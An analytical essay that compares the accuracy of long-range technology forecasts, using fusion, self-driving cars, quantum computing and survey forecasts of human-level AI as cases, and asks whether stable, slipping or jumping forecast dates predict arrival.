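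Kahn and Wiener had expected to do much better, writing that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, considers whether this meant something weaker than a 90% chance of each innovation arriving. But Kahn and Wiener also gave a second list of "less likely" innovations, with odds that imply chances of up to 83%, so they must have put those on the first list higher still. If the 100 innovations were independent and each had a 90% chance, we would expect about 90 successes, give or take three. The forecasts weren't independent, but that is unlikely to explain a shortfall of 45.

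A forecast that something will happen by 2000 counts as correct even if it happens in 1975, so a list of such forecasts can be wrong only by being too optimistic. In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) also penalised forecasts that were too pessimistic. They counted a forecast as successful if the event happened within 30% of the forecast period on either side of the predicted date, so a ten-year forecast could be off by three years and a 30-year forecast by nine. In their collection of about 300 technology forecasts, 38–39% of those up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of the longer ones did.

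Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, applied the same rule to 435 forecasts made at least ten years ahead, on subjects from technology to population. About 35% succeeded, including 37% of those about technology. The success rate was almost the same at ten years as at more than twenty, so the drop that Fye's team found did not continue over longer periods. Because the rule allows more error for longer forecasts, a constant success rate still means typical errors grow roughly in proportion to forecast length.

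These hit rates sound poor, but a perfect understanding of some technologies would produce worse ones. Suppose a breakthrough has a constant hazard rate and an average wait of 30 years. A forecaster who knows this and says "in 30 years" succeeds if it comes between years 21 and 39, which has a probability of

e^(−0.7) − e^(−1.3) = 22%.

No other date does noticeably better, and the figure is the same for any average wait. Good forecasters of a very unpredictable technology can therefore get the same score as bad forecasters. Fye's 14% is lower still, so bad luck in timing doesn't fully explain it, although some of those forecasts may have been for things that will never happen.

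Mullins estimated that random guesses would succeed 21% of the time and concluded that every forecasting method beat them. The results don't support this for forecasts based on expert opinion, which succeeded only 17% of the time. The statistical test showed only that chance could explain the shortfall, not that experts beat guessing. Open Philanthropy, which commissioned the study, also found the study's model of random guessing unconvincing in *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* (2019).

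### Whether and when

Mullins found that long-range forecasts were as likely to be too early as too late. This finding covers only events that happened, so it does not necessarily contradict the long delays in fusion and self-driving cars. The table leaves out the 12 most extreme errors, as Mullins did, and two methods with eight or fewer forecasts each.

| Method | Forecasts | Event happened | Within 30% of the forecast period | Average timing of events that happened |
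|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extrapolating numerical trends | 78 | 67% | 49% | 0.6 years late |
| Judging trends without numbers | 36 | 69% | 42% | 0.4 years early |
| Computer and mathematical models | 107 | 59% | 38% | 1.4 years early |
| Scenarios and games | 128 | 50% | 31% | 0.8 years early |
| Asking experts | 58 | 33% | 17% | 6.3 years early |

Across all methods, 187 of the 423 forecasts had no arrival date to compare with the prediction. If half of the other 236 were late, about 72% of all the forecasts were for events that came late or not at all. This figure is rough because some forecasts were about quantities such as economic growth, for which "late" has little meaning.

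Experts' forecasts show the problem most clearly. Two-thirds of the events they predicted didn't happen, and the rest happened six years earlier than predicted, on average. Averaging the date errors would make these experts look too pessimistic, when their main mistake was predicting events that never happened. Nearly all of these forecasts come from one RAND study published in 1964, and a few describe things that seem to have existed already, such as a light rocket weapon much like the bazooka of 1942. Including those forecasts would make the experts look more pessimistic about timing than they were.

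Fye and her colleagues suggested that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen and numerical methods are best at predicting when. In Mullins's larger collection, forecasts based on numerical trends did better at both. But people usually extrapolate a trend when they already have data on something that exists, so these forecasts may also have been easier to make.

### What the scorers could not check

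Mullins could verify only 57% of the forecasts that seemed clear enough to check. Open Philanthropy gives examples of forecasts that are hard to score. One, from 1964, said that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, and a scorer would have to decide how accurate a forecast must be to count as reliable. Another, about a central data store with "wide access", could have come true in any of several decades, depending on whether wide access means thousands of people or billions.

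A forecast's score can also depend on whether we measure the error in quantity or in time. A 1972 forecast was that carbon dioxide in the air would reach 380 parts per million by 2000. The level that year was about 370, an error of under 3%, but it didn't reach 380 until around 2005. The forecast was therefore excellent on quantity but five years off on the date. For a technology with a threshold, the date matters more, because the technology may not be useful until it achieves the last 3%.

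Most of these studies also leave out technologies that nobody predicted. Funk (2017) looked for them in *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability*. Between 2001 and 2005, the magazine *Technology Review* named 40 coming breakthroughs, seven of them too vague to match to a market. Of the other 33, only four had sales of more than $10 billion a year, mostly by 2015. Eight technologies that the magazine had never listed passed the same mark, including smartphones at $400 billion. Funk found those eight in the business press after they had succeeded, so they show that the magazine missed a lot, but they can't be used to calculate a rate. 2015 was also early to judge laboratory research, since Gross and colleagues found a median of 32 years from first test to widespread use.

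In a pilot study, people who were briefed on policy, economic and social factors before forecasting a technology's future gave wider ranges than people who had no help. Such briefings are a sensible remedy for overconfidence, but the wider ranges will be better only if they contain the eventual outcomes more often.

### Smooth and threshold technologies in the collections

None of the collections separates threshold technologies from those that improved smoothly. The nearest substitute is a comparison between information technology and other fields. About 80% of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts on computers and communications were accurate, compared with less than about half in other fields. Albright attributes the difference to the steady trends that the costs and capabilities of computers were already following in 1967.

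Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, found a similar gap. They took 81 forecasts for about 2020 from five sources published between 1991 and 2000, one of them a novel. Ten Army scientists scored the forecasts from 0 (not true) to 1 (entirely true), and the average was 0.76. Forecasts about technologies that gather or process information averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, vehicles and protection averaged 0.65, a gap that chance would rarely produce.

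The overall score of 0.76 is not comparable with Mullins's 35%. A forecast counted as true if any advanced country had a tested system, a product on sale or even an experimental version in use. By that standard, a forecast of driverless taxis would have counted as true once the first small service opened. Kott and Perconti, who both held senior posts at the US Army Research Laboratory, also left out vague forecasts and scored the rest two years early. They removed phrases such as "if sufficient progress is made", which made some forecasts more definite than their authors intended.

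Information technology is only a rough proxy for technology that improves smoothly, since some of it, such as chess programs and codebreaking quantum computers, also has thresholds. Kahn and Wiener's best and worst forecasts fit the distinction between smooth progress and thresholds better. Among the best were business use of computers and many applications for lasers, both of which already had paying users in 1967. The worst included human hibernation and cheap, effective defence against ballistic missiles, which would have to work reliably before many customers wanted them. Nobody would buy a hibernation method that only half of patients survive, and few would buy a missile defence that usually fails.

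## Whether stable, drifting or jumping forecasts predicted arrival

Suppose experts now expect a new kind of reactor and a new kind of aircraft to arrive in 2040. Ten years ago, they expected the reactor in 2040 and the aircraft in 2030. If the experts reason well, this history shouldn't make either date more trustworthy, because today's date for the aircraft already reflects whatever they learned from its delay. Many people would still trust the reactor's date more, but anyone who judges a forecast by how it has moved is assuming that forecasters make some consistent mistake.

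People commonly trust a forecast date that stays the same, dismiss a technology whose date keeps getting pushed back, and take a sudden jump to an earlier date as a sign that arrival is near. The forecasts for fusion, self-driving cars and quantum computing allow a rough test of each judgement.

### The slip rates compared

| Forecast | Period | Change in the forecast date | Slip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
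| First fusion plant on the grid (curve fitted to published estimates) | 1992–2002 | 2011 to 2030 | 1.9 |
| | 2002–2012 | 2030 to 2040 | 0.95 |
| | 2012–2022 | 2040 to 2040 | 0 |
| ITER's first fusion with deuterium and tritium | 2010–2016 | 2027 to 2035 | 1.3 |
| | 2016–2024 | 2035 to 2039 | 0.5 |
| Self-driving vehicles, average of several uses | 2021–2023 | 2 to 3 years later | 1 to 1.5 |
| | 2023–2025 | 1 to 2 years later | 0.5 to 1 |
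| Codebreaking quantum computer, year with even odds | 2022–2025 | 2038 to 2038 | About 0 |

The slip rates for the first fusion plant fall in equal steps because Takeda and colleagues fitted a parabola, whose slope changes by the same amount every year whatever the data. The equal steps are therefore not evidence that confidence recovered steadily. The 1.9 figure also depends almost entirely on one report from 1989.

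For quantum computing, the year by which experts gave even odds of arrival hardly changed between 2022 and 2025, although their probability of arrival within ten years rose from 10–27% to 28–49%. A ten-year probability isn't enough to determine the even-odds year, which also depends on how the probability grows afterwards. If the hazard rate were constant, the low estimate of 28% within ten years would put even odds 21 years away, in 2046. But the low estimate for fifteen years in the *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025* was 51%, which puts even odds in about 2040. The near and middle parts of a forecast can also move in opposite directions. Mosca and Piani reported that the high estimate for the next five years rose from 6% in 2022 to 14% in 2024. Over the same period, the even-odds year moved from 2038 to 2039.

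The wide answer categories add more uncertainty. Interpolating between the answers to the 2024 survey puts even odds in 2037 using the high estimates and in 2042 using the low ones. For the 2025 survey, the dates are 2035 and 2040. The five-year gap between the high and low readings is more than twice the two-year change between surveys. Some experts may not expect even odds by any date. In the full 2024 results that Mosca and Piani published, four of the 32 experts chose "about 50%" or less even for 30 years ahead.

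A forecast that combines several methods can change when the methods are reweighted, even without new evidence. *Quantum Horizon* (Gershteyn and Alber, 2026) estimated when a quantum computer could break the signatures that protect Bitcoin and Ethereum. Expert surveys pointed to about 2038–2040 and the paper's hardware model to about 2052. Weighting the two equally produced a median of 2046, a year that was not especially likely under either method. Raising the surveys' weight from a quarter to three-quarters moved the median from about 2050 to 2041, a change that a reader who saw only the two dates might attribute to a breakthrough.

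### Stable dates

The expected date of the first fusion plant stayed at 2040 between 2012 and 2022. We don't yet know whether that date is right, because 2040 is still ahead and no plant has been built. There are reasons to doubt that steady progress towards a known goal kept the forecast stable.

The average forecast for a first fusion plant stayed at 2040 for a decade, but the individual estimates varied. The eleven that Takeda and colleagues collected from 2020 to 2022 range from 2030 to 2051, and they come from different people than the estimates of a decade earlier. The expected path to a plant also changed. In 2012, ITER was due to begin deuterium-tritium fusion in 2027, about 13 years before the first plant. By 2022, ITER's date had slipped to 2035, leaving only five years. Anyone who had planned to learn from ITER before building a plant should have moved the plant's date too. The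 average stayed at 2040 partly because later estimates included some from companies and national programmes that did not intend to wait for ITER.

A forecaster can also keep a date by changing the milestone, as Helion did with its 2028 plant. The stable dates that proved right were for short, well-understood steps, such as Waymo's promise to open in Austin and Atlanta in 2025. Waymo's date may have stayed stable because the company had experience in other cities, and that stability is weak evidence about a plant that nobody has built.

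### Dates that kept slipping

Self-driving cars are the clearest evidence that a slipping date doesn't mean failure. The industry's expected dates slipped in both periods, yet McKinsey counted more than 700,000 driverless taxi rides a week in the United States and China combined by the time of its third survey. The surveys asked about large-scale use, which still hasn't arrived, so they show only that a technology can enter service while the expected date for its wide use keeps slipping.

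In fact, every technology that arrives late has a positive slip rate. Suppose a forecaster says a milestone is N years away and it actually takes M years. By the time it arrives, the forecast date must have moved back by M − N years over a period of M years, so its average slip rate is

(M − N) / M = 1 − N/M.

| Milestone | Forecast wait | Actual wait | Average slip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First uranium bomb, from 1941 | 2.5 years | 4 years | 0.38 |
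| Google's driverless rides, from 2012 | 5 years | 8 years | 0.38 |
| Ignition at the National Ignition Facility, from 2009 | About 3 years | About 13 years | About 0.8 |

The result is always below 1 for a technology that arrives, so we would expect a slip rate between 0 and 1 from an ordinary delay. Rates above 1 look worse, but they may be temporary, and they can't continue until the technology arrives. The expected dates for self-driving vehicles slipped by 1 to 1.5 years per year between 2021 and 2023, just before the number of rides began to grow quickly.

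Slippage may be more useful for correcting a date than for deciding whether a technology will work. The table of slip rates has four cases in which one measured period follows another, and the rate fell in all four. Extending the old rate would have given too late a date each time, while assuming no further slip would have given too early a date in three cases. Halving the old rate would have come fairly close in those three. This is only a hint, because two of the four cases come from the fusion parabola, which would have produced a falling rate anyway.

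Forecasts can also become more pessimistic right up to a breakthrough. In 1938, Leo Szilard grew more pessimistic about a nuclear chain reaction, but his forecast didn't account for an experiment he didn't know about.

### Jumps closer

Nobody surveyed physicists before and after the discovery of fission, so we can't measure how far their predicted dates moved. For the older cases in this table, "jump" therefore means a sudden rise in confidence among people working on the problem.

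| Jump | What prompted it | What checking found | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powered flight, 1901–1902 | The Wright brothers' measurements of wings | Their next glider flew much as calculated | First flight in 1903 |
| Chain reaction, 1939 | The splitting of uranium | Teams in Paris and New York found enough spare neutrons | First reactor in 1942 |
| Atomic bomb, 1940 | A calculation of how much uranium was needed | The amount was far too low, but a bomb was still feasible | First bombs in 1945 |
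| Fusion, 1958 | Neutrons from Britain's ZETA machine | They did not come from a hot plasma | No power plant |
| Fusion, 1968 | The hot plasma in the Soviet T-3 machine | A British team confirmed the temperature in 1969 | No power plant |
| Self-driving cars, 2015–2017 | Demonstrations and investment | Far too few miles to measure safety | Small driverless services from 2020, but no mass use |

Three of these jumps came within five years of arrival, and three did not lead to what people hoped for. Self-driving cars were the mildest failure, because small driverless services followed within a few years.

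A technology can also arrive without a jump in forecasts. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in 2020, and the industry then pushed back its forecasts for wide use, so someone waiting for experts to predict earlier dates would have missed the launch.

### What separated the true jumps from the false ones

One possible explanation is the kind of evidence behind each jump. Forecasts for flight and the chain reaction jumped after measurements that held up when people checked them. ZETA's measurements did not hold up, and nobody had measured how often self-driving cars made serious mistakes.

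Investment could not replace that measurement. In February 2017 Ford committed $1 billion to Argo AI, a start-up less than a year old, and Argo closed in 2022. Money can bring a date closer by paying for the necessary work, as it did for the atomic bomb. But the American government spent most of the bomb's budget after physicists had worked out roughly how much uranium it needed. Investors in driverless cars had no comparable figure for how much safer the cars had to become.

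T-3 is a counterexample. An outside team reproduced its most important result, but the machine still fell short of a reactor by a factor of at least 100, and no power plant followed. The calculation behind the bomb is the opposite exception, since it was badly wrong but still led to the right conclusion.

A better rule might therefore require checked evidence that the remaining gap is small, or that engineers know how to close it. The Wrights would pass, because they could calculate that their machine needed about 7 horsepower and would get 9. ZETA, T-3 and the cars of 2017 would all fail. But the chain reaction would also have failed in 1939, since the estimates for a real reactor passed the critical level only a few months before it ran. A stricter rule prevents false alarms but gives much less warning.

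It is also easy to find a rule that fits six cases. If an irrelevant feature is present in three of them at random, the chance that those are exactly the three true jumps is 1 in 20. Someone who tried ten unrelated features of this kind would have a 40% chance of finding at least one perfect fit. The cases aren't independent either, because the reactor and the bomb both followed from the same discovery.

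The recent rise in expectations for quantum computing passes the looser test because it followed a published demonstration of error correction and detailed calculations of how many qubits a codebreaking machine needs. The stricter test is harder to apply. Gershteyn and Alber put the largest machines of mid-2026 at about 1,000 to 1,200 physical qubits, while the smallest design for breaking a 2048-bit RSA key with cat qubits needs 22,593. That is only about twenty times as many, but the design assumes qubits far more stable than any that exist.

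### Evidence from forecasting tournaments

There is much better evidence on how good forecasters revise their estimates of political events. Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020), in *Small steps to accuracy*, studied a tournament that an American intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. Forecasters gave probabilities for events such as a president losing office by a certain date, and could change them at any time. The study covered 481 questions and 515 people, each of whom had revised their forecasts on at least ten questions.

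The researchers randomly split each person's questions into two halves. They measured how the person revised forecasts in one half and how accurate they were in the other, so that a few lucky questions couldn't produce the result. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, which runs from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst). Always forecasting 50% scores 0.5.

| Pattern of revision | Average Brier score |
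|---|---|
| Small and frequent | 0.29 |
| Large and frequent | 0.37 |
| Small and infrequent | 0.39 |
| Large and infrequent | 0.43 |

The average revision was 20 percentage points. In a statistical model that accounted for several habits, someone whose typical revision was 10 points had an expected score of 0.33 (lower is better), compared with 0.39 for someone whose typical revision was 31 points. How often people revised made about as much difference. Those who often re-entered the same forecast did slightly worse than those who almost never did, with an expected score of 0.37 compared with 0.35. This is weak evidence against trusting people because they stick to their numbers.

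Smaller revisions would not have made these people more accurate. When Atanasov and colleagues recalculated the forecasts with every revision shrunk by up to 30%, the final scores worsened by up to 4%. Making the revisions 20–30% larger improved the scores by 0.3%. People who made small revisions did better mainly because their first forecasts were better and needed less correction. People who revised often started no better than others but improved more over time.

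Some of this might apply to technology forecasts. If a forecaster's dates swing by a decade with every announcement, the earlier dates probably had little evidence behind them. But half the tournament's questions closed within 81 days, and forecasters could learn from their scores. Small revisions mainly indicated how accurate a forecaster's first forecast was, and someone who forecasts fusion may never find that out.

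Evidence about threshold technologies can also arrive in large steps, as it did with the discovery of fission. Atanasov and colleagues warn that their results may not hold where large shifts are common, such as in drug trials, where results come out in a few very informative steps. A rule that favoured small revisions would reward a good forecaster in every year without a breakthrough, then penalise the same forecaster for making a large, correct revision when the breakthrough came.

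Forecasters with motives other than accuracy may also behave differently. Atanasov and colleagues cite a study by Fildes and colleagues of professionals who adjusted the output of statistical models. Their large adjustments improved the forecasts, but their small ones made them worse, possibly because people made small changes to look attentive. The tournament rewarded only accuracy, but a company executive who revises a launch date is also speaking to investors and customers.

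### What a proper test would need

The series in the table track milestones that have not yet been reached, so they cannot show which of the three hypotheses is right. The people whose forecasts are averaged also change. In 2023 the quantum survey seemed to show experts pushing their dates back, but Mosca and Piani found a smaller delay among the 18 people who had answered every survey so far, so part of the apparent shift came from asking different people. Definitions change too, and many of the forecasters sell the technology or protection against it.

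A better data set would follow the same forecasters every year. They would give probabilities for several fixed milestones, such as a first demonstration, a first sale and use by a million people, along with a probability that each never happens. They would also state any funding their forecasts assumed, any financial interest they had and their reasons for changing a forecast. Judges who didn't know the outcome would classify each reason as a reproduced measurement, a new requirement estimate, a demonstration, new money or something else.

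Researchers would have to choose the technologies at the start, including many that will fail. They should then compare technologies with the same current forecast, because a technology forecast for next year is more likely to arrive soon than one forecast for 2060, however those forecasts have changed. For example, they could compare two technologies both forecast to arrive in ten years, where one forecast has just jumped closer and the other has not.

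Researchers would need many more than six cases. Suppose half of the technologies whose forecast dates had jumped closer arrived within ten years, compared with a quarter of the others. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 58 technologies in each group. They would need more if many of the technologies depended on the same discovery, as the reactor and the bomb did.

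Researchers could use old budget requests, company reports and repeated surveys instead of waiting decades to see whether new forecasts come true. They would need to pick the technologies from lists made at the time, such as a magazine's 1980 list of promising inventions, which would include forgotten failures as well as successes. The old documents would rarely give probabilities, but many would give dates, and we would already know what happened to most of those technologies.

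## How forecasts of human-level AI have moved

AI researchers have answered nearly the same survey questions several times since 2016, so their forecasts are among the better documented for a technology that hasn't arrived. Most of the questions are about *human-level AI*, roughly an AI that can do whatever people can do. Forecasters define it in different ways, and AI could transform society before meeting any of the definitions.

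### Early predictions

Some early forecasts of AI were far too optimistic or far too pessimistic. In a talk on the history of AI predictions, the researcher Stuart Armstrong said that the organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave the field its name, basically expected near-human AI from a few months' work. That slightly overstates their claim, since their proposal promised only "a significant advance" on some of the problems. In 1965, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that AI had nearly reached its limits.

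Researchers who answered an early survey were more cautious. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) cites a poll that Donald Michie published in 1973, in which most respondents said human-level AI would take at least 50 years. They were right that it wouldn't arrive before 2023, but they gave only a lower limit.

The roboticist Hans Moravec based his forecasts of human-level AI on when computers would match the brain's speed. According to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), he forecast in 1988 that it would arrive in 2010, and in 1999 that it would arrive in 2040. His date slipped 30 years in 11 years, a slip rate of 2.7. Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg used the same approach and forecast the late 2020s.

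The best-known claim about these forecasts is that human-level AI is always about twenty years away, which would be a slip rate of 1. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) collected 95 predictions and found that experts and non-experts both most often put it 15 to 25 years away.

AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* traced the mistake in the comparison of experts with non-experts to a misread spreadsheet column, which recorded how people had reached their predictions, not whether they were experts. Kurzweil and Moravec each appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong re-sorted the predictions by the forecaster's profession.

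| Group | 10–25 years away | More than 75 years away |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers trying to build human-level AI | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

Each group made few predictions, so the percentages are rough, but ordinary AI researchers chose the famous range only about a quarter of the time. People trying to build human-level AI chose it most often, and someone who thought such AI was a century away would be less likely to take up that work.

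### Surveys since 2016

Published predictions come only from people who wanted to make one, a problem that surveys avoid. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported that the median respondent gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2040–2050. AI Impacts then began a larger series of surveys, inviting everyone who had recently published at leading AI conferences.

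*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 survey and compares it with those of 2016 and 2022. All three surveys defined high-level machine intelligence as existing when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The researchers asked when such machines would be feasible, whether or not anyone used them, assuming that science continued without major disruption. Respondents had to ignore tasks for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as jury service. The researchers then averaged everyone's probabilities and found the year in which the average reached 50%.

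| Survey | Respondents | Even odds by | Years away | Slip rate since the previous survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 | – |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 38 | −0.2 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 | −11 |

The forecast date moved 13 years earlier between the last two surveys, which were 14 months apart, giving a slip rate of about −11 years per year. None of the series for fusion, driverless cars or quantum computing moved nearly as fast in either direction. OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the two surveys.

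The jump holds up fairly well. AI Impacts originally reported the 2022 date as 2059, and its later revision changes the size of the jump by only a year. The 2023 survey covered six publication venues instead of two, but respondents from the original two had much the same opinions as the rest. Only 15% of the people contacted took part, but the invitation didn't reveal the detailed topics. People who had studied in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years sooner than others and, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, were less likely to respond, a known bias that made the date later.

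Forecasts for nearer events moved much less. The year by which respondents saw a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence moved from 2029 to 2027. For 32 narrower tasks, the expected date moved one year earlier on average, and 11 of the tasks moved later. We would expect some difference, because a general speed-up takes more years off a long wait than a short one. Moving the forecast from 2060 to 2047 shortened the wait remaining in 2023 by about 35%. The same cut would bring a task six years away about two years closer, which is still twice the average change.

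The steady date between 2016 and 2022 may also hide changes in individual researchers' forecasts. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a separate survey from late 2019, in which researchers gave even odds by 2060 for machines that could do almost every task people can do. Among those who had also answered in 2016, the date had moved from 2062 to 2076, a slip rate of more than 4. The group was small and the change wasn't statistically significant, so this is weak evidence that researchers were becoming more pessimistic.

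AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024 but was slow to publish the results. In April 2026, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* still gave 2047 as the latest large survey's forecast for human-level AI.

### All tasks or all occupations

AI Impacts asked another group of respondents when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. They gave even odds of this happening by 2116, which is 69 years later than the date for every *task*. An occupation seems to be a collection of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every occupation too.

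The form of the question also mattered. Half of the respondents gave the year by which they saw a 50% chance of human-level AI, and the other half gave the chance that it would arrive by a set year. Adamczewski (2024) published the raw answers in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*

| Milestone | Median wait for a 50% chance | Median chance by a set time |
|---|---|---|
| Every task | 20 years | 50% within 40 years |
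| Every occupation | 70 years | 10% within 50 years |

Depending on the form of the question, the typical researcher thought machines would have a 50% chance of doing every task in 20 years or in 40. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so this difference comes from the questions rather than from who answered them.

Grace and colleagues don't know why respondents gave such late dates for occupations. Only those asked about tasks had to assume that science would continue undisrupted. Those asked about occupations had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named a job they thought machines would be among the last to do, most often one in computing or mathematics. Some may also have imagined employers actually replacing workers, despite being told to consider only feasibility.

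Adamczewski combined the two questions, using the median forecast instead of the average, and got a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. Adamczewski had very little confidence that the median was the better choice, but either method is defensible. News reports mostly mention the much earlier date for tasks. The date for occupations also moved 48 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, so researchers almost certainly came to expect faster progress, but it is much less clear how many years closer they thought human-level AI had come.

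### A panel that answers repeatedly

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of AI experts and *superforecasters*, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. Panelists spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025).

In April and May 2026 the institute asked them about artificial general intelligence, which it defined as a commercially available system that meets two conditions. It must outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks they do. It must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. The panellists forecast when most of the panel would agree that such a system existed. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives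 a median date of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. (A footnote describes the milestone differently, as beating the *top* human performance on most non-physical tasks.)

Those dates assume that the milestone comes before 2100, which the median member of each group thought 80% likely. Without that assumption, the experts' answers imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050 (half of 80%). The experts put the conditional chance at 75% by 2065, so interpolation gives a 50% chance overall by about 2057.

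That is later than the AI Impacts survey's 2047, even though the panel's milestone excludes physical work and the panel made its forecast more than two years later, after rapid progress. This may be partly because the milestone requires a system that is on sale and convinces most of the panel.

The institute did not give an earlier date for the same milestone, so we can't calculate a slip rate. But it did repeat a 2025 question about AI's impact by 2040, answered on a ten-point scale where 8 is a "technology of the century" such as electricity. Among people who answered both times, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters.

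The institute had also reported that the panel's experts saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) pointed out that the experts had instead predicted what share of the panel would choose "rapid" as the best description in 2030. That share is not the probability of rapid progress, since an expert certain that 23% would choose "rapid" would also be certain that most would not. The institute has since revised its report and its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*.

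### Later in 2025, earlier in 2026

Prediction markets have given earlier dates than either survey. By early 2026 they centred on the 2030s, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. People can join or leave a market at any time, so its date may move because the forecasters have changed. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* avoids this problem by following named individuals. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, all moved their dates later during 2025, but Kokotajlo and Lifland moved theirs earlier in 2026. The post's chart rounds the forecasts to four dates, and some of its ranges are guesses, so it is too coarse for calculating slip rates.

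Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) explains the outward move. Its writer had thought unusually fast progress in 2025 was quite plausible. When it didn't happen, the writer rightly lowered the chance that AI would fully automate AI research by 2028.

By mid-2026, the AI Futures Project had moved its forecast dates slightly earlier (*Q2.5 2026 timelines update*, 2026). The project's model forecasts a narrower milestone, an AI so good at programming that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code.

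### Milestones that have resolved

We can score some forecasts of narrower milestones. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the best Go programs, guessed that a computer would need perhaps ten more years to beat a top player without a handicap. AlphaGo did it in March 2016.

In July 2025 several AI models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that few mathematicians had expected this so soon. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters had put the chance of AI winning gold by 2025 at 2.3%, and AI experts had put it at 8.6%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* notes that both groups also underestimated progress on three standard tests of AI models.

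The largest errors were about research mathematics. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, researchers expected AI to be able to prove theorems worthy of top journals in 22 years, and to solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in 27. About three years later, on 20 November 2026, an Anthropic mathematician working with the company's internal models proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the Millennium Prize problems. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, solved dozens of open problems within a few months, and calls this unprecedented in the history of science.

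These successes make the survey look more pessimistic than it was. If AI does a task after three years that was forecast to take 27, the forecast can only have been too long, and any long forecasts that were too short have not yet had time to fail. To score the survey fairly, we would need results for all 39 tasks. The researchers also got the order wrong, since they expected AI to wire a new house five years before it could prove publishable theorems.

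Forecasts for a fixed date don't have this bias. Around the start of 2025, 421 people, many of them junior AI professionals, predicted where AI would stand at the end of that year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts with the outcomes.

| Measure | At the time of the forecast | Forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research tasks (human experts = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
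| Fixing real software problems | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| Very hard mathematics problems | 24% | 40% | 41% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

On the five ability tests, two forecasts were almost exact, two were too low and one was too high. These forecasters expected much faster progress than most, so their results don't contradict the large underestimates elsewhere.

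Revenue was the biggest surprise. The starting figure was out of date, and the correct one was about $6.4 billion. Many forecasters assumed revenue would double or triple each year, but even tripling the correct figure gives only $19.2 billion. On this measure, the common view that AI's abilities grow quickly while its use lags behind was wrong. But revenue measures only what customers pay, not how much more they produce. The forecasters also overestimated public concern about technology, partly because some expected AI to disrupt the job market more than it did.

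### Using the errors to correct the dates

The size of the error on one milestone is a poor guide to the error on another, even when the same people made both forecasts. The Riemann hypothesis was resolved almost nine times sooner than the survey forecast for a famous open problem. Applying the same correction to the survey's date of 2047 for machines doing every human task better and more cheaply would have moved that date to about August 2026, but machines could not do this by then.

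Accuracy over a single year doesn't show whose long-range forecasts are better either. Among the 421 forecasters, those who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 were about as accurate over the year as those who expected it later. People can agree on next year's test scores and still disagree about how much the tests measure. Ege Erdil, for example, has argued that human-level AI is decades away, but Epoch AI points out that people like Erdil may expect fast progress on benchmarks and think it means less.

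The dates will take longer to test. In 2023 researchers gave a 10% chance that machines could do every task by 2027, so if 2027 passes without such machines, we will learn almost nothing about how good the forecast was. Half of the 421 expected such machines by 2030.

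## Which of these technologies advanced AI resembles

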